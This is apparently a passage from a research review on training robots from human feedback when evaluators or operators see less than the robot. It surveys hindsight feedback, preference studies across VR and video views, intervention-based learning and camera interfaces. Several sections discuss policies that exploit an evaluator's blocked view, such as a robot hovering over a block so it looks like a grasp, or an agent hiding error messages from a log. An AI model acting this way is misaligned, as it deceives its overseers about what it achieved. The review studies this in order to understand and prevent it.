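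They tested the method on chatbots that advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, a purchase was valued at −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise between 0 and 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. Another language model played the customer and supplied the training feedback. With one common training algorithm, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings was rated 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average value to the customer was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the value to 0.18.

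The researchers then had 200 people make simulated purchases with two versions of a chatbot. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once people learned whether the product met their requirement, the immediate-feedback version's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's stayed at 3.71. Average value was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback version and 0.43 for the hindsight version, and the shares of people who regretted their decision were 64 and 23 percent. This is good evidence that early ratings can hide a large difference in quality. But participants only tested the finished chatbots, so the study doesn't show how well training on real people's hindsight would work.

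A robot's mistakes also often become obvious later. In the grasping illustration, the program could raise the arm after every trial before asking for a judgment. A held block would rise with the hand, while a block behind a hovering hand would stay on the table. Because the arm rises in every trial, the robot can't avoid this check and gains nothing by staging a display of its own. A physical robot can do this without a simulation. If engineers simulate the outcome instead, they have to start from the block's true position, because a simulation based on the misleading camera image could show the hovering hand lifting a block it never held.

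Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and rewards range from 0 to 1, then stopping after N steps changes the difference between two returns by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result covers consequences that happen too late for the evaluator to see, but it assumes they can judge what they do see. It therefore doesn't cover a hairline crack that stays hidden or a near miss that leaves no trace.

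### How well the assumptions fit robots

Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees the full state of the world and only the evaluator has a limited view. Robots don't meet this assumption; *OHP-RL* (2026), a method for training robots with human interventions, describes the full state as not directly accessible. The proof of Theorem 4.5 doesn't depend on what the policy sees, though. It compares the apparent and true values of two policies, so it also works if "best" means the best policy the robot can run with its own sensors. A robot with poor sensors may be less able to adjust its behaviour to what the evaluator can see, but it can still learn to hover if hovering gets more reward.

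The proof also applies to the success labels that many current robots learn from. Suppose an evaluator marks a trial as a success whenever they think the grasp is more likely real than not. If q is above one half, they mark hovering as a success every time and a plain grasp only 60 percent of the time. If q is below one half, they never mark either as a success. The same subtraction works with the labels in place of G_obs, so a worse policy that scores higher under these labels must still have benefited from the evaluator's errors.

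Some technical conditions are less likely to hold. The derivation of G_obs requires that a given trial always produce the same recording, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who checks a side camera on randomly chosen trials, although such checks would probably help. It also lets the learned score depend on the trial as a whole, whereas many reward models add up separate scores for each moment. If the last second of a clip shows that the robot never held the block, a person will reinterpret everything before it, and a sum of separate scores may not capture that.

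Theorem 4.5 also assumes perfect optimisation, since it describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited data and a perfect search. Training on a real robot stops much earlier, possibly before the robot discovers hovering or even learns to grasp. The theorem therefore can't predict how often robots will exploit a blocked view, and no experiment in the paper involves a robot. The software tasks also make hiding unusually easy. An agent can keep an error message out of the log by adding a few characters to a command. A robot has to move its hand into the right place, and a slight movement of the block may reveal what it is doing.

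The least realistic assumption may be that engineers know the evaluator's belief. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs can differ between people. Beliefs probably also change with experience, since someone who has just discovered a fake grasp is likely to trust the next one less. A laboratory could estimate q by mixing in clips for which a force sensor had recorded whether the robot was holding the block, and asking evaluators how likely they thought it was that the robot was holding it. The laboratory would have to repeat this for different people and camera positions, and whenever the robot's behaviour changed. For a single grasp, adding a side camera would usually be less work.

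## Experiments on preferences given from different views

If a robot learns from what evaluators believe they saw, changing their view should change their feedback. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested this with 31 people, who compared the same robot routes in virtual reality (VR), top-down video and first-person video. The robot drove past a person instead of handling objects, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a gripper blocks the view. It is still useful, and unusual, because it kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed only how people saw it.

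### The same routes in three views

The researchers trained four navigation policies to behave differently in a simulated space with boxes and a person standing still. They ran two of the policies from the same start to the same goal and recorded both routes. Participants wearing the VR headset stood where the simulated person stood. The first-person video showed the view from the same spot, with a camera that turned to follow the robot. The top-down video showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin marking the person's position.

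Each of the 31 participants judged their own 25 pairs of routes in all three views, giving 2,325 judgments. The order of the views varied between participants. Participants watched the two routes in each pair one after the other, without replays, and had to choose one.

When the same person judged the same pair of routes in two views, they chose the same route 69 percent of the time if the views were VR and either video, and 67 percent of the time if the views were the two videos. Random answers would agree 50 percent of the time.

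De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. The agreement figures alone don't establish this, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, and people are not perfectly consistent even when nothing changes. Suppose a participant has a fixed preference for each pair, whatever the view, but chooses the other route one time in five. Two answers agree if both follow the preference or both depart from it:

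0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain the whole result. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough guide to how consistent people are. In its experiment with videos of a robot arm, people who saw the same pair of videos twice on an ordinary labelling screen gave the same answer 79 percent of the time. If the participants in the VR study were equally consistent, the change of view would explain the remaining 11 percentage points or so, but the two studies used different tasks.

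The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, since random slips should cancel out. When participants changed their choice between VR and a video, they tended to favour shorter, straighter routes in the video, and sometimes routes that passed closer to the person. They also favoured straighter routes when watching from above than when watching first-person video, probably because a detour may look like wasted distance from above, while someone in a headset sees the robot coming towards them. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two routes in a pair differed.

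A later experiment from the same laboratory in Bonn supports the idea that people judge a close pass differently when they see it from above. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people a simulated robot driving between walking pedestrians. Participants watched from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and from the position of a pedestrian 2.53 metres away. They rated how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird the robot seemed on a seven-point scale. Averaged over three versions of the robot's behaviour, the disturbance score was 2.7 from the near position, 2.3 from overhead and 2.2 from the far position. The near score was significantly higher than the other two.

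The difference is modest, and ratings of how sociable the robot seemed did not differ significantly between the overhead and near views. The overhead view was also flat while the other two were immersive, so comparing it with them changes both viewpoint and immersion. Still, someone watching from above may approve a route that the nearest pedestrian finds unpleasant.

### Confidence and spatial understanding

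Participants in the 2025 study felt more confident about their judgments in VR than with either video. They also said they understood the space more clearly and could express a preference more easily in VR than in first-person video. About 80 percent ranked VR the most useful of the three views, and about 90 percent ranked it first for intention to use. Participants did not rank any view as significantly easier to use than the others.

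These answers give good reason to expect that people will be willing to use VR, but little evidence about whether they judge better with it. Participants also found the headset more fun, which may have raised their other ratings. Confidence is a poor measure of quality. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, one group was 10 percentage points more consistent than the other but not significantly more confident.

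### Three policies from three sets of preferences

De Heuvel and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the judgments from each view, then used each model to train a navigation policy. They weighted the learned reward at 20 percent and an ordinary navigation reward at 80 percent. The navigation reward favoured reaching the goal and penalised collisions, delay and jerky movement. They also trained a fourth policy without human preferences. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated trials per policy.

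| | VR | Top-down video | First-person video | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |
| Trials with a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The VR policy left the person 13 cm more room than the top-down policy without taking a longer path, which fits the shift in people's choices. The top-down policy passed 5 cm closer to the person than the policy trained without human feedback, so feedback from the top-down view may have slightly worsened the robot's behavior around people.

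People watching first-person video tended to choose shorter, straighter routes than they chose in VR, yet the policy trained on those first-person judgments took the longest and most winding routes. Some of the differences between policies may therefore come from chance in training rather than from people's judgments. Training several policies on each set of judgments would help separate the two. The collision rates are too close to rank the policies, since chance could produce a gap of 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 trials per policy.

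The experiment provides evidence about which of two collision-free routes people prefer. It can't show whether people miss collisions, because the researchers removed every route that had a collision or crossed itself before anyone saw it.

The study also had no correct answer to compare the judgments with, since a person who is happy for a robot to pass at 1.2 metres isn't making a mistake. Its results therefore can't show which view reveals what people really want. Researchers could test this by driving a physical robot along both routes past each participant, asking which route they preferred, and checking which of the three views had best predicted the answer.

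### Adding measurements to the video

Engineers can show evaluators measurements of what the video doesn't make clear, instead of changing the camera. Lyu and colleagues built a labelling screen that displays such measurements. They first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm moving a can from a table to a bin. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would consider contact force and power use if they had the information, but couldn't see either in the video. One participant had overlooked a minor collision between the can and the table.

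The resulting system, FARPLS, uses the simulator's records to calculate 11 features of each trial, including the number of collisions, the greatest force at the end of the arm, the can's distance from the table edge and the path length. Buttons below the two videos replay important moments, such as each collision or the moment the robot picks up the can. A chart shows how far a trial's most unusual feature is from the average and marks the other trial's value for comparison.

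The system is also designed to keep people attentive. It starts with pairs that differ in obvious ways, so that people learn what to look for. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then shows praise if the person gives the same answer or a suggestion to take a break if they don't.

To test FARPLS, the researchers had 21 people use it and another 21 use a plain screen with two videos and a progress bar. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Consistency on the repeats was 89 percent with FARPLS and 79 percent with the plain screen, a statistically significant difference. Labelling took an average of about 31 minutes with FARPLS and 22 with the plain screen, because the extra information took time to use.

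The FARPLS group also received the reminders and a different order of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the measurements. Greater consistency also doesn't mean greater accuracy, because a person can fail to notice the same contact every time.

The measurements could reveal some things that the video hid. The clearest example is contact force, which 14 of the 21 people with the plain screen said they had overlooked. FARPLS could display the force measurement, but only when force was the most unusual feature of one of the two trials. It could therefore omit a hard squeeze if the trial's speed was even more unusual.

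The researchers handled collisions better, giving each one its own button. They also captured still images of important moments from whichever camera showed them best. For collisions, that was not the front camera used for the main videos. All 12 people in the first study had preferred the front view, so people's preferred view may not be the one that shows contact most clearly.

Nobody in the plain-screen group said they had overlooked collisions. That answer means they considered collisions when choosing, but they may still have missed some. They also seem to have had little sense of what they were missing. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they might be overlooking important details, the two groups gave almost the same average answer (4.0 and 3.9).

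Lyu and colleagues did not test whether FARPLS changed people's choices when one trial contained a contact that the main video didn't show. Every trial in their data succeeded, so the experiment provides no evidence about false success. They also had too few labels to train a reward model. The same display would need force and contact sensors on a physical robot.

### Judging in the room and judging from video

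Two recent systems for ranking robot policies differ greatly in what their evaluators can observe of each trial. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) had evaluators at seven universities test policies on physical robot arms. The evaluator arranges the objects, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing. The study collected 612 comparisons of seven policies.

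Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, tested robot policies in simulation. Their program reconstructs a scene from a frame of a real robot video, and the policies attempt the task in the reconstruction. Crowdworkers watch two of the resulting videos side by side, describe what each robot did, and choose the better one or call a tie. They made 8,749 comparisons of six policies. A vision-language model, given information that the crowdworkers don't have, also scores progress.

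| | RoboArena evaluator | RobotArena ∞ crowdworker | RobotArena ∞ automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Physical | Simulated | Simulated |
| What the judge sees | The scene in person | Two videos | Video frames and the recorded positions of the robot and objects |
| Evidence of contact | Anything they see or hear | Anything visible in the video | The simulator's contact data |

A person in the room can walk round the table, hear a knock and pick up the object to check for damage, but they can still miss things, especially if they stand in one place. Neither system asks its human evaluators a separate question about contact or harm. Some evaluators evidently mention collisions in their written explanations. Atreya and colleagues used a language model to summarise the comments on one policy, and its list of common failures includes hitting cabinets and shelves. But there is no count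 of these collisions, and an evaluator who doesn't mention one may have missed it or thought it unimportant.

The written explanations add information that the progress scores miss. In 11 percent of RoboArena comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores, often because the scores were equal but the evaluator still clearly preferred one policy. In one case, both policies completed the task, but one had dropped its object and picked it up again. The progress score didn't reflect the drop, which would matter for a fragile object such as a glass.

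Jangir and colleagues report that requiring written reasons made people's annotations more accurate. This is plausible, since someone who has to describe both attempts has to watch both, but the researchers give no figure for the improvement, so the claim is hard to weigh. Crowdworkers also had to judge at least 8 of 10 test pairs correctly before taking part. They chose test pairs with clear differences, so the test would exclude careless people but wouldn't show whether the others could spot a light contact.

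The crowdworkers and the automated judge ranked the six policies in the same order. This is encouraging for overall rankings, but it doesn't show that the crowdworkers noticed the contacts in the simulator's data. A ranking combines thousands of judgments and mostly reflects which policies complete their tasks. The automated judge is also instructed to lower the score only for severe damage and to ignore minor disturbance, so many contacts would not affect its scores.

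The two systems tested different policies in different scenes, so comparing their results doesn't show how much an evaluator misses by watching a video instead of being in the room. But RoboArena stores a video of every trial, so researchers could show these recordings to crowdworkers and compare their choices with those of the original evaluators, who were in the room.

### Do people miss contacts that a log records?

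No published study appears to have collected people's preferences or success labels from video while a log or an on-site observer recorded contacts and near misses that the viewers might have overlooked. This is a serious gap, because the concern about hidden contact depends on how often people overlook it.

The closest experiment, in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested one human expert. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) built TouchSafeBench, a set of safety tests, from simulations of a mobile robot sharing rooms with a person. The simulator recorded every contact. They mainly studied automated judges, but also had the expert classify the clips without seeing the answers. In one task, the expert had to say whether the robot was operating safely, hitting something in the room or hitting the person.

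For 600 clips across two tasks, the expert saw images from cameras on the robot's arm and at the simulated person's head. For another 300, they also saw two outside views. The results use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of real collisions the expert found and the share of their collision reports that were correct.

| Expert's F1 score | Arm and head cameras | With two outside views |
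|---|---|---|
| Robot is hitting something in the room | 34.2 | 60.2 |
| Robot is hitting the person | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Robot is about to hit something in the room | 51.4 | 67.5 |
| Robot is about to hit the person | 69.0 | 82.9 |

A score of 34 could mean that the expert found about a third of the collisions with furniture and walls and was correct in about a third of their reports. Wang and colleagues explain that neither of the first two cameras covered the robot's whole body and a light contact leaves no visible trace. The outside views helped a good deal, but the expert still made many mistakes.

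In clips where the robot came within 1.5 metres of the person but no collision followed, the expert also wrongly predicted a collision 47 percent of the time with the first two cameras and 22 percent with the outside views. The percentages fit 15 false alarms in 32 clips and 4 in 18. With so few clips, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The test counts these close approaches as safe, so it doesn't measure whether people notice a near miss and rate the robot lower for it.

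This is good evidence that a careful person can miss contacts when the cameras don't cover the robot, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often robot evaluators miss them. Another expert might do better or worse. The expert always judged the narrower views first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Each clip had images from only three moments, and a full video would probably make some collisions easier to spot. But the expert knew to look for collisions, while someone asked which of two trials is better may be watching the object and the goal.

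Other studies compare people with automatic records but treat the person's judgment as the standard. For *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), one of the researchers watched 400 simulated trials to check a program that detects physically impossible contacts. Among 200 trials that the program had passed, the researcher found one error it had missed. This is a sensible check, but it can't reveal errors that both missed.

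The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could film a robot arm with several cameras while sensors recorded its contacts, then select trials in which a contact was hidden from one camera but visible from another. One group would judge the trials from the first camera and another from the second. A difference between the groups' preferences would show the effect of hiding the contact. After making all their choices, participants would also say whether the robot had hit anything, because someone who prefers a trial with a collision may have seen it and not minded.

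## Corrections and demonstrations by operators who see something different from the robot

When people take the controls, a limited view affects what they do as well as what they approve. If the operator can't see everything the task requires, the robot makes mistakes that nobody corrects. Operators may also see things the robot's cameras don't record. They then steer the robot for reasons that are missing from the recording, so it can't learn when to do the same. Both problems can occur in one trial. For example, someone standing beside a cupboard may miss the robot's forearm touching a glass at the back, yet see a mug on a side shelf that the robot's camera doesn't cover.

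### Learning from a supervisor who does nothing

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, developed a method that learns from a supervisor's inaction as well as their corrections. They assume the supervisor considers some actions good enough in some situations, leaves the robot alone while it sticks to these, and takes over as soon as it doesn't.

The program learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the robot picks the action with the lowest cost. Each trial supplies up to three kinds of constraint:

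- **The supervisor leaves the robot alone:** Q(s, a) ≤ B
- **The supervisor is about to take over:** Q(s, a) > B
- **The supervisor is in control:** Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

The researchers set the threshold B to zero. Breaking a constraint adds a penalty equal to the size of the violation. If the program currently gives a step a cost of 2 and the supervisor let that step pass, the penalty is 2, and training pushes the cost down towards zero.

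Robots can learn useful behavior from the periods when a supervisor chooses not to intervene. Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn and compared their method with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that copies only what the supervisor does after taking over. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps of human control to reach collision-free driving (223 against 311), but its car weaved from side to side. Its steering was almost twice as jerky as a human driver's, while the new method's was about 20 percent jerkier than the human's. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from emergency swerves, whereas the new method also learned that the smooth driving before them was acceptable. Spencer and colleagues also show that a policy trained only on recoveries can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

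### What inaction means when the view is blocked

The researchers didn't test a supervisor with a blocked view, so this example is an inference from their constraints. Suppose a robot takes 60 steps to lift a mug out of a cupboard, and at step 20 its forearm knocks a glass that the supervisor can't see. The supervisor notices nothing wrong and doesn't intervene, so the program labels all 60 steps good enough, including the knock.

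Noticing the damage later may not help. Suppose the glass rolls into view at step 45 and the supervisor takes over. In the car experiments, the program labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. The same rule would label steps 31 to 45 as bad and step 20 as good enough, so the robot would learn to avoid some harmless movements and keep the movement at step 20 that caused the problem.

Seeing the mistake occasionally may not fix this either. Spencer and colleagues start from an objective that counts broken constraints, before they smooth the penalties. If the robot makes the same knock in ten trials and the supervisor catches it in two, labeling the knock bad breaks eight constraints and labeling it good enough breaks two, so minimizing the count means labeling it good enough.

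With HG-DAgger, a knock the supervisor doesn't see adds nothing to the training data. The robot doesn't learn to avoid the knock, but it doesn't learn that the knock was approved either. Learning from the supervisor's inaction is therefore most useful when the supervisor can see well, and riskier than copying corrections alone when they can't.

Studies suggest that human supervisors respond mainly to visible trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a navigating robot relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. A robot that lifts the mug smoothly while its forearm pushes a glass off the shelf shows neither sign. Even when people step in, their corrections may be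 poor. In *Q-OIL*, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

A more detailed model of the supervisor helps with some of this. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people step in when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do:

P(step in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

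Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and c is the effort of taking over. If the supervisor's action is worth 2 more than the robot's and c is 1, the supervisor steps in with probability Φ(2 − 1), or 84 percent. If the supervisor can't see the problem, the two actions look equally good to them, and the probability falls to Φ(0 − 1), or 16 percent.

The model allows for supervisors who wrongly expect the robot to act well, but it assumes they know the situation. In principle, the program could attribute a supervisor's failure to intervene to a mistaken expectation. But the data don't distinguish a satisfied supervisor from one who couldn't see, and Korkmaz and Bıyık treat inaction as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough. To tell the two apart, the program would need a record of what the supervisor could see at each moment.

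### Catching errors late, or before they happen

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) deals with supervisors who react late, either because they are distracted or because a small error becomes apparent only as it accumulates. After an intervention, the supervisor rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (the robot had already crashed or could no longer be saved).

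The program uses these ratings to compare stretches that led to an intervention with uneventful ones. It ranks the uneventful stretch higher only if the supervisor was at least as strict during it. An uneventful stretch under someone who steps in only at the last moment therefore doesn't rank above one that a stricter supervisor interrupted over a minor slip. The program then learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

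The researchers tested this in a simple driving simulator with human experts. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction as approval (Spencer's method) | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Copying corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Ratings of delay | 34% | 24% | 40% |

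On the highway, Spencer's method performed worse than ignoring inaction. Zhu and colleagues explain that late interventions made its cost estimates too optimistic, because it treated states as acceptable when the supervisor just hadn't reacted yet. On the other two roads, it did slightly better than HG-DAgger, so delay doesn't always cancel the benefit of learning from inaction.

These experts were slow to respond to traffic they could see. A supervisor with a blocked view may never discover the error, in which case there is no delay to rate. The method's automatic ratings are more promising for hidden contact. The researchers also let the car drive unsupervised, and the simulator rated the trial 4 whenever the car crashed or left the road. Without these trials, the highway failure rate rose from 34 to 50 percent. On a physical robot, a contact sensor could supply the same kind of label for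 a collision that nobody saw.

Another approach shows the operator what the robot is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a physical arm in which a headset draws the next 1.5 seconds of planned gripper motion in the workspace and refreshes it every half second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out. The policy keeps producing plans during the takeover, and the program pairs each rejected plan with what the robot did next under the operator's control. Training then makes the policy favour the operator's motion over the rejected plan. The last plan displayed when the operator lets go counts as accepted, so the program doesn't use it as a bad example.

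With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70 percent with one type of policy and 77 percent with another, compared with 44 and 58 percent for HG-DAgger. The training data consist of the original demonstrations and the moments around each takeover. Long stretches in which the operator did nothing are left out, so a knock the operator couldn't see during one of them wouldn't be treated as good behaviour. However, the preview shows only the path of the gripper's two fingertips, so the operator wouldn't learn from it that the robot's elbow was about to hit something.

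### Steering through an awkward camera

An operator who can't see the work directly often has to use a camera placed wherever it fits, and some positions make steering much harder. Ramesh, Konstant and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Manually Acquiring Targets from Multiple Viewpoints Using Video Feedback* because aircraft assembly workers often have to reach into spaces they can't look into. Participants used the arrow keys to move a cursor to a target on a virtual table. A small figure at the table's edge marked the viewpoint from which the keys matched the cursor's movement, and the researchers moved the camera around the table.

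In the first experiment, each of 192 people worked from one fixed viewpoint. Movements took 47 percent longer with the camera 135 degrees round the table than with it behind the figure, and 49 percent longer at 225 degrees, the matching position on the other side. The cursor also took a longer path. People did noticeably better from directly opposite, at 180 degrees, than from either of these positions. Whether the camera looked down at a slant or straight down made no significant difference.

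The good result at 180 degrees makes sense because every direction is reversed, and people can learn to press the opposite key. At 135 degrees, pressing "forward" sends the cursor diagonally towards a lower corner of the screen, and no such simple rule works. The awkward views also slow people down more on difficult targets than on easy ones.

In the second experiment, 112 people worked with a camera view that changed after every target. The current camera angle mattered most. The previous angle had no significant effect, and movements took only about 2 percent longer than with a fixed view. Keeping the same angle or jumping by 90 degrees caused the least disruption. People were 7 percent slower to start moving after one of the 45-degree jumps than after a 90-degree jump in the same direction. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that when the view must turn 180 degrees, two 90-degree steps may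 be easier.

The task was two-dimensional and controlled by keyboard, and the target was always visible on screen, so the study measures how much an awkward view, rather than a blocked one, impairs performance. In teleoperation, software can also rotate the controls to match the camera, which is not possible for people working with their own hands.

A longer path matters more when a robot will copy it. In November 2026, the Maniformer team, which builds data collection systems with the robot company AgiBot, published *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. It reports that policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90 percent of the extra path length. If a bad camera angle causes an operator to take detours, the robot would probably learn much of that extra movement too.

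Delayed video causes similar trouble, because the operator sees where the robot was a moment ago. In the team's simulated test, adding 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average time to reach a 2 cm target, from about 13 to 26 seconds. Operators overshot, waited for the video to catch up, and moved back.

### Actions whose reason is missing from the recording

An operator who sees more than the robot can produce training data in which the robot acts for no visible reason. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* gives the example of someone who watches a gripper from the side and closes it at the right moment, while the only recording comes from a front camera whose view is blocked.

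The Maniformer team tested this with a two-armed robot and a block placed outside its initial view. The robot had to pick up the block with the nearer arm and put it in place. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways. The team trained a policy on each set of demonstrations and ran 30 trials per policy.

| How the operator demonstrated | Correct arm | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
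| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

A policy that copies demonstrations learns how likely each action is, given what its own cameras recorded. When the operator reached straight for the block, the opening image looked the same whether the block was on the left or the right. If the block is on each side half the time, the best the policy can learn is:

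P(left arm | opening image) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

More demonstrations of the same kind would only estimate this half more precisely.

Restricting the operator to the robot's view didn't help, because the operator still knew where the block was and chose an arm using that knowledge, which the recording didn't capture. When the operator made the robot lean over first, the block appeared in the recorded images before the choice of arm. The policy could then learn to look and to use the arm on the side where the block appeared. It also needs to keep enough recent images to include the ones that show the block.

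The improvement in arm choice is clear even with 30 trials, since the difference between 53 and 100 percent has a 95 percent interval of 27 to 64 points. The improvement in task success is less certain. The same kind of calculation gives an interval of about −5 to 45 points for the 20-point gap between searching and the aligned view. If every successful trial used the correct arm, the three policies succeeded in about 67, 75 and 60 percent of the trials in which they chose correctly. Searching therefore seems to have helped the robot choose an arm but not handle the block better.

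The team has a commercial interest in how people collect robot data, and the experiment used one simple task designed so that the opening image couldn't reveal the answer. The result still convincingly demonstrates the mechanism. Its importance in ordinary data depends on how often operators act on something the cameras missed, which the experiment doesn't measure.

The team recommends judging demonstrations by how direct and smooth they are, as well as by whether they succeed, because robots copy detours. But leaning over to look makes a demonstration longer, so a filter that kept only the shortest demonstrations could remove the ones that show the robot how to find the block. The team therefore advises keeping movements that gather information.

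### When matching the views does help

In another task, restricting the operator's view alone improved the robot's performance. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, trained small wheeled robots to push scattered boxes into a central bin. An operator steered one robot while watching either the whole workspace or only the live video from that robot's front camera. With the same amount of data, about an hour of driving, all the policies trained on camera-only demonstrations did substantially better than those trained on demonstrations given with a full view.

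The difference is probably because the Maniformer operator knew the one fact that mattered, while someone driving among 28 scattered boxes and other robots has to keep looking for the next move. If the operator sees only through the robot's camera, the recording includes this searching. But the researchers used a single operator, so that person's habits may have contributed.

Engineers can also give the robot the information it is missing. *RAIL* (2026) tested four standard imitation methods in four simulated environments where a computer-controlled teacher could observe more than its student. The methods performed poorly, but all four matched or approached the teacher's performance when the students received the same information as the teacher, which suggests that the missing information was a main cause of the failures. For a physical robot, the equivalent is to record the view the operator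 uses, such as one from a side camera on the gripper, and feed it to the policy.

Sometimes it even helps if the operator sees less than the robot. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people insert pegs into holes of different shapes by steering a robot through its own cameras. For some demonstrations, they masked the shape of the hole on the operator's screen but left it visible in the recording. These operators had to work by trial and error, and a policy trained on their demonstrations did better with new shapes than one trained on demonstrations by operators who could see the shape.

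The paper's theory explains why. Part of the bound on the policy's shortfall on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator's decisions draw on information about the particular task, and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter halves this part, as does demonstrating four times as many tasks. An operator who can't identify the hole demonstrates a search that works for many holes, and the robot learns to search the same way.

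Blocking the operator's view helps only when the objects are sturdy enough to withstand the search. A peg can touch the wrong part of a hole several times without damage, but an operator who has to find a wine glass by bumping into it would teach the robot to do the same.

### Objects that nobody can see

In some tasks, neither the person nor the robot can see the object. In *BEAC*, Tahara and Matsubara (2025) taught a robot arm with a claw to dig a buried rock out of sand. The robot's observations were the claw's position and speed and the forces at its wrist. A person demonstrating this task has to guess where the rock is while searching for it and removing it, which is tiring and makes the demonstrations inconsistent.

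The method separates searching from digging. The arm first searches with a preset motion while the person monitors the force readings. When the person thinks they have located the rock, they press a button and steer the claw themselves. The robot learns when to switch and how to dig, but not how to search, because that motion is already programmed.

The robot can't make either decision from a single force reading, since packed sand and rock may give similar readings. A recurrent neural network therefore summarises all the robot's readings and actions so far. To make the summary useful, the researchers train the network so that other networks can reconstruct earlier readings and predict later ones from it.

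After ten demonstrations, the robot removed the rock in 80 percent of tests, compared with 5 percent when it copied unstructured demonstrations. Both parts of the method were necessary, since the robot succeeded in only 20 percent of tests using the preset search without the summary and 15 percent using the summary without the preset search.

The three people who gave demonstrations also found the structured version easier. On average, they rated its mental demand at 2.3 out of 5, compared with 4.0 when they had to search themselves. Strong collisions between the claw and the rock caused an average of 0.7 emergency stops per person, compared with 2.7 without the structured search. The sample is small, and the preset search suits a rock buried within a known patch of sand. A robot feeling for a mug at the back of a cupboard would need a gentler search that adapts to what it touches.

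Tahara and Matsubara mention that demonstrators occasionally used sight and sound, while the robot's policy received no images or audio. If a person stops digging because they hear the claw scrape against rock, the robot has to detect the same moment from force and movement alone. Adding a microphone to the robot's inputs would be a simple way to test how much the missing sound matters.

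## Interfaces that give the person more or better views

A person who can't see a contact or judge a distance may do better with another camera, a display that conveys depth or a view they can move. Researchers have tested such interfaces mainly on people steering robots, and good ones help operators work faster and fail less often. It is much less certain that they lead to more accurate labels or safer policies, because few studies have tested for those outcomes.

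### How the displays work

The simplest option is to show the views from several fixed cameras side by side. One camera can show what is hidden from another, but the person has to work out how the views fit together. A wrist camera on the robot's arm gives a close view of the gripper, but it has to go where the arm goes, so a shelf or the side of a bag can easily block it.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) illustrates how two such cameras complement each other, although it tested four policies rather than people. It reports depth errors in 40 to 65 percent of trials without the side camera, and sideways errors in 30 to 45 percent without the camera on the arm.

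A stereo display shows each eye the image from a different camera. A point at depth Z appears in slightly different places in the two images:

shift = f · B / Z

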